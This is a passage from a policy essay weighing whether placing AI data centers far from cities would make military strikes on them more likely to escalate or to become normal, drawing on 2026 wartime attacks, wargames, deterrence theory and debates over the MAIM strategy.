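The 2026 attacks are weak evidence against the earlier argument that fear of nuclear retaliation would usually prevent an attack on a data center, wherever it was. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, bombed commercial data centers deep inside Russia, which has thousands. But the two countries had been at war for more than four and a half years, and Ukraine had already struck Russia's oil refineries and the warehouses of its largest online retailers. Iran was also already under attack when it hit Amazon's data centers, and it chose sites in other countries rather than on American soil. A Chinese or American government that launched a preventive strike in peacetime would be taking a much larger step than either Ukraine or Iran did.

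The attackers were also not trying to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence. The October strikes in Russia came closest to that. Reuters described them as "appearing to target" Russia's ambitions in AI, and Sberbank and Yandex are its leading developers. But Ukraine described the strikes as a response to Russia's attacks, and it has no frontier AI project of its own whose lead it might want to protect. Russia is also behind in AI. Sberbank estimates that Russian developers trail the world's leaders by up to nine months, while the Council on Foreign Relations cites a Kremlin-aligned university's estimate of as much as three to five years. The Council expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race.

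Russia's own AI work may suffer more. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks set the country "far behind in the AI race". Neither company had said by mid-October whether the strikes damaged any supercomputers. Yandex later moved all three of its supercomputers to a new location. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020, and sanctions make even those hard to replace.

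The wider loss was limited. The data centers that Ukraine hit in October held roughly 11% of Russia's capacity, and most services were back within about a month, although full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Similarly, in the quantitative model described earlier, a single wave of attacks did little to delay a country that could keep adding chips. A country that can't easily buy more would recover more slowly, so China, which faces American restrictions on advanced chips, might lose more time than the United States from an attack of the same size.

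The attackers also used cheap weapons. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three within four days. When each attack costs little, spreading computers over half a dozen places may not be enough protection. The United States and China are too far apart to attack each other with such weapons from their own territory, and the missiles that could cover the distance are expensive, so each additional target would be harder to justify. The 2026 attacks are a better guide to the risks to data centers within a few hundred miles of an enemy, such as those in the Gulf or Eastern Europe.

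### How companies and governments responded

Most of the responses aimed to protect data and machines rather than the people living beside them. Amazon advised its Gulf customers to move their work to regions outside the war. Ukraine already kept critical data in allied European countries, and some Ukrainian companies began moving theirs abroad after the September attacks. Moving data abroad is harder for Russian companies because their government requires them to store it in Russia. Some were still looking for backup sites in Kazakhstan and Belarus, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government.

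Copying data abroad works well for protecting bank records and court files. It would preserve a partly trained AI model too, but the owner would still need tens of thousands of spare chips to continue training it. To protect AI compute, the owner has to spread the chips out, hide them, bury them or defend them.

Yandex has opened data centers in secret locations and made backups the default for its customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Meduza had suggested that Yandex might also follow Wildberries, an online retailer that decided to spread its stock over smaller warehouses after Ukrainian drones hit its large ones. Hiding data centers and dispersing them could both put more people at risk, because a small data center is easiest to conceal in an ordinary building among other buildings. A company trying to save its chips may therefore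 end up doing the opposite of remote siting. Meduza notes that a few European data centers occupy former Cold War shelters, which could survive a drone strike, but a campus the size of Colossus 2 would not fit in one.

Even Russia, a large military power, struggled to defend data centers against air attack. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear why the defenses near Yandex's data centers had failed. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, said Russia has "a big country" to cover and not enough air defense to do it.

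Russia's digital development ministry said in October that it was discussing the protection of data centers with the military. A decree that President Vladimir Putin issued in August also allows the state to take over the running of poorly protected facilities. Alexander Kots, a Russian military blogger, said Sberbank defends its property better than Yandex, because Sberbank's services kept working after the Balakovo attack. The comparison is unfair because the Balakovo data center was not due for completion until early 2027, so its loss could hardly have interrupted any services.

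Ukrainian Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi said that military leaders had discussed how to protect data centers and that planners should prepare for the worst case. Zelensky asked other countries to respond to the attacks, but neither he nor Koretskyi offered a detailed plan for moving the sites.

Location has been more of an issue in the Gulf, where governments had hoped that cheap land and energy would attract the world's AI companies. The plan for Stargate UAE is reportedly under review, and insurance for such sites has become more expensive. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that Amazon, Microsoft, Google or Oracle can honestly assure customers in the region that the disruption won't happen again. RUSI is less pessimistic about investment, since the region still has the energy and the money. It wants governments to find out which essential services depend on which data centers, and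 to decide whether to require physical protection for foreign-owned sites. The discussion in the Gulf is therefore mainly about which country should host a data center, and much less about how far it should be from the nearest neighborhood.

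## Would a limited strike on a remote data center stay limited?

The attacks of 2026 happened during wars, so we can't infer from them what would follow a single strike between two nuclear powers at peace. The objection's fifth premise begins with the claim that such a strike would escalate, meaning that the fighting would spread or intensify. The attacker would presumably want a limited strike, one that hit a few targets and that the victim understood would go no further. Whether the strike would stay limited matters greatly because, in the earlier calculation of expected deaths, even a 1-in-10,000 chance of a wider war outweighed all the deaths at the data center.

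### Fewer deaths and a clearer message

Leaders can more easily decide not to strike back when an attack has killed few people. In January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Asad, an Iraqi base that housed American troops, in revenge for the killing of Qassem Soleimani. Iran had warned the Iraqi government, the troops took shelter, and nobody died. President Trump said the next morning that Iran "appears to be standing down", and he imposed sanctions instead of bombing. Doctors diagnosed brain injuries in more than 100 of the troops after the crisis had passed. If the missiles had killed 70 Americans, Trump would have found it much harder to respond only with sanctions.

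An isolated target may also make the attacker's purpose easier to understand. If missiles destroy server halls on empty ranchland, the obvious explanation is that the attacker wanted to destroy the chips. If they destroy a street of houses along with server halls in Memphis, American officials have to work out whether the attacker was careless or meant to terrorize the city, and they might guess wrong.

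India tried to send a clear message of this kind to Pakistan in February 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. Indian jets bombed what India called a terrorist training camp near Balakot, inside Pakistan. India's foreign secretary described the attack as "non-military" and said the camp was on a forested hilltop far from civilians. Pakistan said the bombs had killed nobody, but it still retaliated the next day. Its bombs fell on open ground, which Pakistan said was deliberate. It also shot down an Indian jet, captured the pilot and sent him home two days later.

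Both governments limited the damage, and the fighting ended within days. But the low death toll did not prevent retaliation, and the crisis may have been more dangerous than it looked. Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, later wrote that officials on each side believed the other was preparing its nuclear weapons.

### Wargames about drones and crews

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested whether the presence of a crew could explain such different reactions.

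In one exercise, 28 people with military experience worked in seven teams, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft. In the scenario, a fictional country shot the aircraft down over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that it was an unarmed drone, and the other three read that it was a plane with a crew of four, all of whom had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

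All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes, while none of the four drone teams did. The drone teams preferred measures such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that those three were exactly the ones that lost a crew.

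The teams also talked about their losses differently. Members of the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An officer whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Yet every team spent most of its discussion on preventing further attacks and not looking weak. Even the teams that chose strikes tried to contain them. One hit a single missile site, and another picked aircraft hangars, where it expected fewer casualties.

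Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 American military officers, who read a similar story and chose among five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they wanted a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a piloted aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths alone did not explain the difference.

These results give remote siting less support than they seem to, because the games compared incidents that killed no one with incidents that killed four people. In the earlier illustration, a night strike on a remote campus killed 10 people, and in the games every team recommended strikes after four deaths. The results suggest that a government might respond mildly to the destruction of an empty building, but they don't show whether it would respond more mildly to 10 deaths than to 70.

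The drone was also cheap. Lin-Greenberg puts its price at just over $4 million, and one participant called it "a mostly disposable asset". A frontier AI campus costs tens of billions of dollars. An officer on one drone team said that losing an extremely sensitive aircraft could have justified sending in special forces or bombing the wreckage. The participants were also military planners reacting to an incident over an ally's territory, whereas a president whose own country had just come under attack would face more public pressure.

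Deaths don't always lead to strikes, however. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people aboard. The United States sent a large fleet to the region, but President Richard Nixon did not bomb North Korea.

Mild responses may also encourage attacks. Lin-Greenberg used another wargame to show that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones if they expect little retaliation. He still thinks drones help keep crises under control, because each incident is less likely to grow. In his book, quoted in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". If remote data centers did the same, there could be more strikes, each less likely to start a war, and the fifth premise would be partly wrong even if the fourth were right.

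### Recognizable limits

Enemies that barely communicate can still observe limits in a war, but Thomas Schelling argued that they need limits both sides can recognize without discussing them. Such a limit usually marks a difference in kind instead of degree. In the Second World War, the armies fighting in Europe did not use poison gas against each other. Everyone could understand a rule against all gas, whereas allowing some would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Rivers and borders can also work as limits. During the Korean War, the United States generally did not bomb targets north of the Yalu River, which separates North Korea from China, and China did not attack American bases in Japan.

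Schelling, as quoted by Lin-Greenberg, wrote that such thresholds "distinguish new activity from more of the same activity". By that test, a missile strike on a remote American campus would cross a very clear line, because no country has bombed the mainland United States with missiles or aircraft on any serious scale. The attacker would then be asking the United States to accept a much vaguer limit, under which the attacker would hit only remote AI data centers. Nobody has defined "remote", and some rural campuses have close neighbors. An attacker could hit a campus on a ranch, then one at the edge of a town, and claim that both strikes were the same activity.

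"Only data centers" might be a better limit. Schelling thought retaliation should be proportionate and obviously connected to the original attack. The most obvious response to the loss of a data center is to destroy one of the attacker's. Each side would then have lost something similar, and both could stop.

That exchange might not stay even if the *attacker's* data centers were near cities. Suppose the United States had moved its campuses to remote areas and China had not. A Chinese strike might kill 10 people in Texas, and the matching American strike might kill 70 in a Chinese suburb. China could reasonably see that as an escalation and respond to it. City avoidance therefore works better as a limit when both rivals practice it, which neither country can ensure by moving only its own data centers.

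### Why the victim might escalate anyway

A nuclear power would regard a missile strike on its territory as extremely serious even if nobody died. In 2018 the Pentagon warned that it might use nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, including attacks on civilians or civilian infrastructure. A president would be very unlikely to use nuclear weapons over one data center, but the policy suggests that American officials would not judge such an attack only by how many people it killed.

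They might also have to react before they knew what kind of attack it was. Critics of the low-yield warhead objected that radar can't show what a missile is carrying, and the same problem applies to conventional missiles. From 2006 onward, Congress refused to fund a Pentagon plan to put conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles, partly because members feared that Russia might mistake one for a nuclear attack.

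Remoteness could reduce that danger or increase it. A missile heading for ranchland is less alarming than one heading for Memphis. But the United States keeps many of its most sensitive military sites away from big cities. In 2025 the company Fermi America announced plans for an enormous AI campus near Amarillo, Texas, beside Pantex, the plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons. Officials watching a missile approach that campus could easily think the weapons plant was the target.

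If the victim of the strike shared the attacker's belief that the project would bring dominance, it would think it had lost a decisive advantage and might fear that the attacker would now achieve dominance first. It would then have a strong reason to destroy the attacker's own AI projects, however few people the strike had killed.

People who believe that whoever gets AGI first will gain an advantage seem to favor drastic action. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who held this belief wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises are only indirect evidence, because participants were responding to a new technology and not to missiles. But after a strike, the same belief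 could make officials feel they had no time to find out what the attacker intended.

The victim also couldn't be sure the attack was over. The attacker might promise that it was, but a government planning to destroy ten more campuses would have good reason to make the same promise. The victim might decide to hit the attacker's missile launchers before the attacker could use them again. The attacker could then mistake this attack on its armed forces for an attempt to destroy its nuclear weapons.

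A strike is more likely to escalate if the armed forces use the data center. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a rival's red lines will depend on how integral AI is to its military capabilities. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) expects clusters of data centers that train and run military AI to become plausible targets, and compares them to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. If a campus helped commanders detect attacks or direct their forces, a strike on it might look like preparation for a larger war. The security scholar James Acton has made a similar argument about satellites and radars that support both nuclear and conventional forces. An enemy might attack them only to weaken the conventional forces, but still raise fears of a nuclear attack.

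Putting a military data center in the desert would not reduce this danger, and moving only military work there could increase it. Lawyers recommend separating military from civilian computing to protect civilians, but an attacker that hit a purely military campus could not plausibly claim to have struck only a business.

### The stability-instability paradox

During the Cold War, some strategists worried that nuclear weapons might make small wars more likely even as they prevented large ones. If neither side dares to start a nuclear war, each may feel safe using a little force, because it expects the other to put up with it. This idea, usually traced to a 1965 essay by the political scientist Glenn Snyder, is now called the stability-instability paradox.

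India and Pakistan are the standard example. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers secretly occupied Indian-held mountains near Kargil, in Kashmir. India fought for two months to drive them out, and hundreds of soldiers died, but India ordered its air force to stay on its side of the line dividing Kashmir. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other's air bases with missiles and drones, then agreed to a ceasefire after four days of fighting. Nuclear weapons did not prevent either conflict, although fear of those weapons may have helped to end the fighting.

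Applied to AI, the paradox predicts that nuclear powers will be fairly likely to carry out limited strikes on each other's data centers, and that few of these strikes will lead to nuclear war. Remote siting would strengthen both effects, because the victim would have even less reason to risk its cities over the deaths of ten technicians, and the attacker would know this. The paradox therefore supports the objection's fourth premise more than its fifth.

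Threats of retaliation have the same weakness. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller considers three ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects: making the attacks likely to fail, threatening punishment and offering reassurance. The editors' introduction warns that threats of punishment will be hard to make credible against limited or deniable attacks. A country that moved its data centers away from cities might have to rely more on defenses or reassurance.

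The prediction holds only if both sides believe their nuclear deterrents will keep working. James Fearon, in the same collection, argues they will. He thinks AGI won't enable a country to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack or to build a perfect defense, partly because the country could never test either one under real conditions. If leaders agree with him, they have less reason to attack a data center, and a limited strike is less likely to grow into a nuclear war.

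But supporters of MAIM think that superintelligence might overcome nuclear deterrence, and a government that bombed a data center to stop superintelligence would probably share this fear. It might think it had less to lose by escalating now than by waiting. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so the danger would remain even if Fearon is right about the weapons.

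### The RAND critics and Mazarr's alternative

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made the most direct criticism of MAIM on grounds of escalation in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published a few days after *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called threats to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive" and feared that states would attack too early. Because nobody can tell exactly when a rival's AI becomes dangerous, each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and misunderstandings would be very likely. They wrote that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

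If that is right, remote siting helps least when an attack is a mistake. A country whose harmless data center had been bombed would know it had done nothing to provoke the attack. It might conclude that the attacker was using fear of AI as an excuse for war, and a low death toll would do little to correct that impression.

Mazarr has since proposed an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. It includes the mutual promise not to attack and the dispersed, defended data centers mentioned earlier. Each country would also gather better intelligence on the other's progress and keep investing in AI, so that neither falls far enough behind to panic. The proposal's most important part is resilience, which also includes preparing society for dangers such as AI-assisted terrorism.

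He doesn't think promises alone would be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. They have at least begun to talk, and AI was among the topics for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026 (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). But a promise not to attack would be hard to verify in advance, because a government that made one could still keep its missiles and later decide to use them.

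Mazarr also wants each country to be able to retaliate in many different ways, so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. This could deter strikes, but if deterrence failed, a strike would be harder to keep limited, because a government that had promised to punish any attack would lose credibility by overlooking a small one.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Even if nobody had proposed MAIM, states would have poor intelligence about one another's AI and fear a sudden breakthrough. Without cooperation, they write, "escalation is unavoidable". In their view, MAIM makes escalation less chaotic because states would discuss in advance which projects they consider intolerable and would begin with mild sabotage. A rival that misunderstood the warnings would then learn of its mistake from a small attack instead of a large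 one.

*Against racing to AGI* agrees that a race also raises the risk of escalation, but still counts that risk as a substantial disadvantage of deterrence. It adds that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that there is always someone who "doesn't get the word". In October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow. Only the pilot died, but the attack nearly provoked American airstrikes on the island. Restraint depended on President Kennedy's decision to wait.

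A ladder of increasingly severe steps also helps only if states climb it gradually. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that covert operations using AI could turn a minor crisis into a major war without passing through the intermediate steps. Even if everyone follows the ladder, the step from hacking a data center to bombing it is very large. A clear warning might keep the victim from mistaking the bombing for the start of an invasion, but it wouldn't make the victim accept the attack.

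The two sides also disagree about how to interpret hardening. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a country which hardens its AI projects after repeated warnings has confirmed its "belligerent intentions". Mazarr recommends hardening because it makes an attack look futile. A frightened country with no plans for dominance would also have good reason to protect its data centers, so hardening is poor evidence of a country's intentions. If rivals treated it as a provocation anyway, countries might leave remote campuses undefended just as a strike on them became more likely.

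### The same strike on two campuses

Suppose China and the United States are at peace, and China believes an American company is using a large, finished campus to automate AI research. Cyberattacks have failed to stop the work. China fires a few conventional missiles at the campus at night and announces that it will attack nothing else. As in the earlier illustration, the strike kills 10 people if the campus is remote and 70 if it is in a city.

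1. While the missiles are in the air, the president has to decide whether this could be a nuclear attack. Location could affect this decision, because missiles heading for a city look more threatening. A remote campus beside a military base would lose that advantage.
2. After the explosions, officials decide whether to believe China's announcement. The remote strike fits it better. In the city, they have to explain 60 deaths outside the fence, and the president has to address the country while rescuers are searching houses.
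3. The president decides whether to retaliate. Location probably makes little difference here. Ignoring a missile attack on American soil would be politically almost impossible, and it might invite another.
4. The president decides how severe the retaliation should be. This is where location could have its largest effect. After the remote strike, the president could destroy one Chinese data center and call the matter settled. After the city strike, many voters and members of Congress would demand more, perhaps attacks on the bases that launched the missiles.
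5. China decides whether to respond again. The location of the American campus no longer matters much. The number of Chinese people killed does, and that depends partly on where China built its own data centers.
6. Both governments decide what to do with their surviving AI projects. Each now has proof that the other will attack, so both may hide their work and speed it up, whichever campus was hit.

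Location matters mainly at the second and fourth steps. As a rough illustration, suppose the United States always retaliates, and goes beyond a matching strike 30% of the time if the campus was remote and 40% of the time if it was in a city. If a matching strike leads to a wider war 2% of the time and a stronger response does so 10% of the time, the overall chance of a wider war is 4.4% after the remote strike (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%) and 5.2% after the city strike.

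On these numbers, remote siting would increase the danger of war only if it made attacks more than 18% more likely. In the earlier model of a strike on a nuclear power, it made them only about 9% more likely, so it would reduce the danger overall. But if the chance that the United States went beyond a matching strike after the city attack were below 35%, rather than 40%, the extra attacks would outweigh the benefit. The result therefore depends on whether 60 more American deaths would raise the chance of a harsher response by more than five percentage points.

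## Would usable threats make attacks on data centers normal?

The objection's fifth premise has two parts, escalation and normalization. Normalization is a lasting change in what governments treat as an ordinary act. Unlike escalation, which happens within one conflict, it also affects later disputes, including those between other countries.

Either can happen without the other. Israel carried out hundreds of airstrikes in Syria in the decade before Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The strikes became routine, and most attracted little attention abroad, but they did not lead to a general war between the two countries. By contrast, armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War, and revulsion at the results helped persuade governments to ban its use in war in 1925.

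Remote siting could help make attacks on data centers normal because a strike that kills few people is easier for other governments to imitate. If missiles aimed at a data center in Memphis destroyed a street of houses, the pictures might turn governments against such attacks for years. Pictures of burned server halls on an isolated campus in West Texas might not have that effect.

### How an attack becomes ordinary

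Governments can make an attack seem more ordinary by planning for it in public, because rivals, allies and voters learn which attacks officials or their advisers consider thinkable. Secret planning has less effect. In 1930 the United States adopted a secret plan for war with Britain, and such a war did not come to seem normal. Repeated threats can also make an attack seem more ordinary if other governments stop objecting to them.

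Strikes that go unpunished also set a precedent. Israel faced few consequences for bombing Osirak in 1981 and even fewer for bombing al-Kibar in 2007, but attacks on reactors did not become common, perhaps because few governments have both a reason and the means to attack one.

Finally, governments can reuse each other's justifications. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel publicly opposed Israel's targeted killings of suspected militants, calling them extrajudicial killings. Sixteen months later the United States killed suspected members of Al Qaeda in Yemen with a drone, and it later defended such strikes as self-defense, much as Israel had. Americans' fear after the September 11 attacks explains most of that change, but Israel had already made legal arguments that the United States could use.

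Attacks on data centers have spread quickly. UNIDIR describes Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's sites in March 2026 as the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centers. By October, Russia and Ukraine were also targeting them. Russia justified its attacks by saying that the sites processed intelligence for Ukraine's forces, which resembled Iran's claim that Amazon's sites supported its enemies. There is no evidence that Russia took the idea from Iran, and data centers are an obvious target for any country at war. The attacks suggest that bombing data centers is becoming ordinary in wartime. They are much weaker evidence about preventive strikes in peacetime, since they all happened during existing wars.

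A rough calculation shows how normalization could affect the case for remote siting. Suppose each strike leads governments to carry out *m* further strikes on average. If *m* is less than 1, the average total is 1/(1 − *m*) strikes, including the first. Using invented values, suppose *m* is 0.2 when data centers are in cities, because the deaths discourage imitation, and 0.5 when they are remote. The total is then 1.25 strikes if data centers are in cities and 2 if they are remote.

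At the earlier tolls of 70 deaths in a city and 10 at a remote site, those strikes would kill about 88 people in cities and 20 at remote sites, so remote siting would still save lives. But if each strike also had a 1-in-10,000 chance of starting the war that killed two million people, expected deaths would rise to about 338 with city sites and 420 with remote ones. Remote siting would cause more deaths than it prevented if the chance of that war exceeded about 1 in 22,000 per strike. This result depends on the assumption that deaths discourage imitation, which may be wrong. Russia continued its campaign after killing four people at a Kyiv office building, and Ukraine responded by attacking data centers itself.

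### What the CNAS report recommends

Mainstream policy institutes now openly discuss a peacetime strike. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes assumes, rather than predicts, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China. He doubts that building it would automatically make either country dominant, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail.

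The report makes nine recommendations to American policymakers, and none is to bomb a data center. The closest is to run a simulated crisis in which officials would work out when and how they might keep China from getting AGI. Stokes also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with allies and with China, with AGI on the agenda.

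Stokes wants the government to consider military strikes, among other interventions. According to a summary by Chinese Press, a Chinese-language news site, an account in the *South China Morning Post* lists diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, including preventive strikes before China has built one. At an online event on September 3, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to an earlier generation of policymakers learning how nuclear weapons worked before deciding what to do about them.

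Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com. He also warns that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. He is less worried about hacking, and writes that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*.

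Press coverage made the report sound more aggressive than it was. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) kept the word "consider", but the headline of WinFuture's German article *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) said that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), also described the report as proposing strikes.

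These accounts misstate the recommendation, but they have some basis, because an exercise on when to intervene treats bombing as a possible choice. The exaggeration can itself affect norms. A Chinese official who reads only the headlines may conclude that Americans now advocate such attacks and plan accordingly.

### The reaction in the United States and China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike data centers because of how China might use them in the future. He warned that an attack could start a war between two nuclear powers.

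Chinese media were equally hostile. The news site Guancha objected to citing a technology that does not exist yet as a reason to attack civilian infrastructure, and said this pushed technological competition toward war. The article in Chinese Press conceded that a think tank's report is not government policy, but argued that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. According to WinFuture, Chinese state media equated the idea with terrorism. The Shanghai outlet Kankan News quoted a local AI researcher under a headline that attributed the proposal to American anxiety.

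The most threatening response came from Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper. According to the Taiwanese news site SETN (2026), Hu said that if the United States attacked Chinese data centers, China would extend its retaliation beyond the Asia-Pacific region and fire missiles at the American mainland. Hu does not speak for the government. Still, within two weeks of the report's publication, an American suggestion to study strikes had led to a Chinese threat of strikes. Repeated threats of this kind could make the idea of attacking data centers familiar on both sides.

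These critics objected to attacking civilian infrastructure and to risking a nuclear war. Both objections would apply equally to a data center in the Gobi Desert. If these objections are typical, moving data centers away from people would do little to make a peacetime strike respectable.

The episode is mixed evidence for normalization. The outcry shows that people do not consider such a strike ordinary. But the idea of attacking data centers has become more prominent in only a few years. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments enforcing a worldwide ban on advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, and many readers considered this view extreme. By 2026 a former White House official was asking government agencies to prepare for the possibility.

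Other institutions had already begun exploring related crises, including RAND in its exercises on AGI. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* urges defense planners to consider how to protect the largest campuses from sabotage and conventional strikes. Preparing to defend a data center does not imply approval of attacking one, so these projects provide little evidence of whether the norm is weakening.

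Stokes's reasoning could also be used against the United States. He considers what a "laggard state" might do to a leader, and in 2026 China was a few months behind the United States. A Chinese think tank can cite an American one that lists preventive strikes among the trailing country's options.

### Whether norms should change

Governments now regard training an AI as legitimate and bombing a data center as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM would work only if governments came to regard frontier training, or even the construction of large data centers, as an act of war. That would be a major change, because governments now compete to attract these data centers.

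Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change anyway as officials come to understand superintelligence. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They think governments will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to their own citizens and other countries once the danger is clear.

The history of targeted killing supports their prediction, since it shows that a frightened government can quickly adopt a practice it used to condemn. The nuclear comparison supports it less well, because governments during the Cold War came to accept the *threat* of nuclear retaliation, while using nuclear weapons remained almost unthinkable. MAIM would require them to accept carrying out the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. In that case, the United States bombed Iran in June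 2025 and went to war with it eight months later.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to accept sabotage only in narrow circumstances, such as an intelligence recursion. They say that threatening sabotage over a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. The interventions in Stokes's exercise are meant to stop AGI, so Hendrycks and Khoja would presumably want a clearer threshold.

A narrow norm could even protect most data centers by making clear that ordinary training does not justify an attack. But each government would judge for itself whether a rival had gone beyond ordinary training. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor's economy could claim to have detected a recursion, and outsiders might be unable to check.

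A norm that allowed cyber sabotage would not have to allow missile strikes. Hendrycks and Khoja note that military hackers already prepare attacks on rivals' technology as part of their normal work. But one of the clearest differences between hacking a data center and bombing it is that bombing kills people. Remote siting shrinks that difference by putting fewer people near the target, which makes it easier for a government to present a missile strike as just another kind of sabotage.

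### Rules that protect nuclear facilities

Governments have written rules against attacking nuclear facilities to keep such attacks from becoming normal. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, which restricts attacks on nuclear power stations, has had a poor record since 2022, even though Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Protocol. In March 2022 Russian troops attacked and seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe, and the fighting set a training building on fire. Drones hit the plant in April 2024, and Russia and Ukraine blamed each other. Neither attack released a large amount of radiation.

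Article 56 also covers dams. In June 2023 an explosion destroyed Ukraine's Kakhovka dam, which Russian forces controlled, and the flood killed at least dozens of people. The article does not cover enrichment plants or research reactors, so it would not have protected Natanz or Fordow even if Iran, Israel and the United States had joined the Protocol.

Members of the IAEA have passed resolutions against attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities since the 1980s. In 1990 they agreed that an attack on a facility under the agency's safeguards, or even a threat of one, would require the UN Security Council to act immediately. The resolutions have no means of enforcement, and a permanent member of the Council can veto any action against itself. In 2022 the agency's board repeatedly called on Russia to leave the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, and Russia ignored the calls.

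In September 2025, three months after the bombing of its nuclear sites, Iran proposed a new resolution against such attacks. Russia co-sponsored it, although Russian troops were occupying Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. After American pressure, Iran withdrew the draft before a vote. The IAEA has achieved more through practical work. It has kept staff at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022, and in 2025 it arranged local ceasefires so that crews could repair the plant's power lines.

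The agreement between India and Pakistan has lasted better. In December 1988, a few years after India had considered bombing Kahuta, the two governments promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. Every January since 1992, they have exchanged lists of the installations and their coordinates. Neither is known to have attacked a listed site, even in May 2025, when they bombed each other's air bases. Rumors spread that India had hit a Pakistani nuclear store in the Kirana Hills, but India denied it, and the IAEA said no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked radiation.

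The agreement may get too much credit, because both countries also feared nuclear war and radiation drifting across the border. But its design probably helped. It has only two members, and each has facilities it wants the other to spare. It covers both civilian and military reactors and enrichment plants, so neither side has to prove what the other is doing inside.

### A rule for data centers

No government appears to have published a draft treaty to protect data centers, and proposals so far are modest. UNIDIR suggests using the UN's new permanent forum on digital security to discuss voluntary norms for infrastructure that civilians and armed forces share. It and the UN human rights office have also begun preparing voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. UN members endorsed a voluntary norm in 2015 against cyberattacks that damage critical infrastructure, but it does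 not cover missile strikes.

The mutual promise that Mazarr proposes is closest to the India-Pakistan agreement. The United States and China might be able to discuss it in future talks on AI. CNAS reports that their leaders talked about AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks. The draft treaty against superintelligence described earlier takes the opposite approach, because it would allow the destruction of AI hardware that breaks its rules.

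Remote siting would make some parts of a protection rule easier to write. Governments could exchange lists of large isolated campuses without revealing much, since they already show up in satellite images. They could also mark the sites with three bright orange circles in a row, as Article 56 allows for nuclear power stations. An attacker that hit a marked campus in an empty desert could not easily claim to have been aiming at something else.

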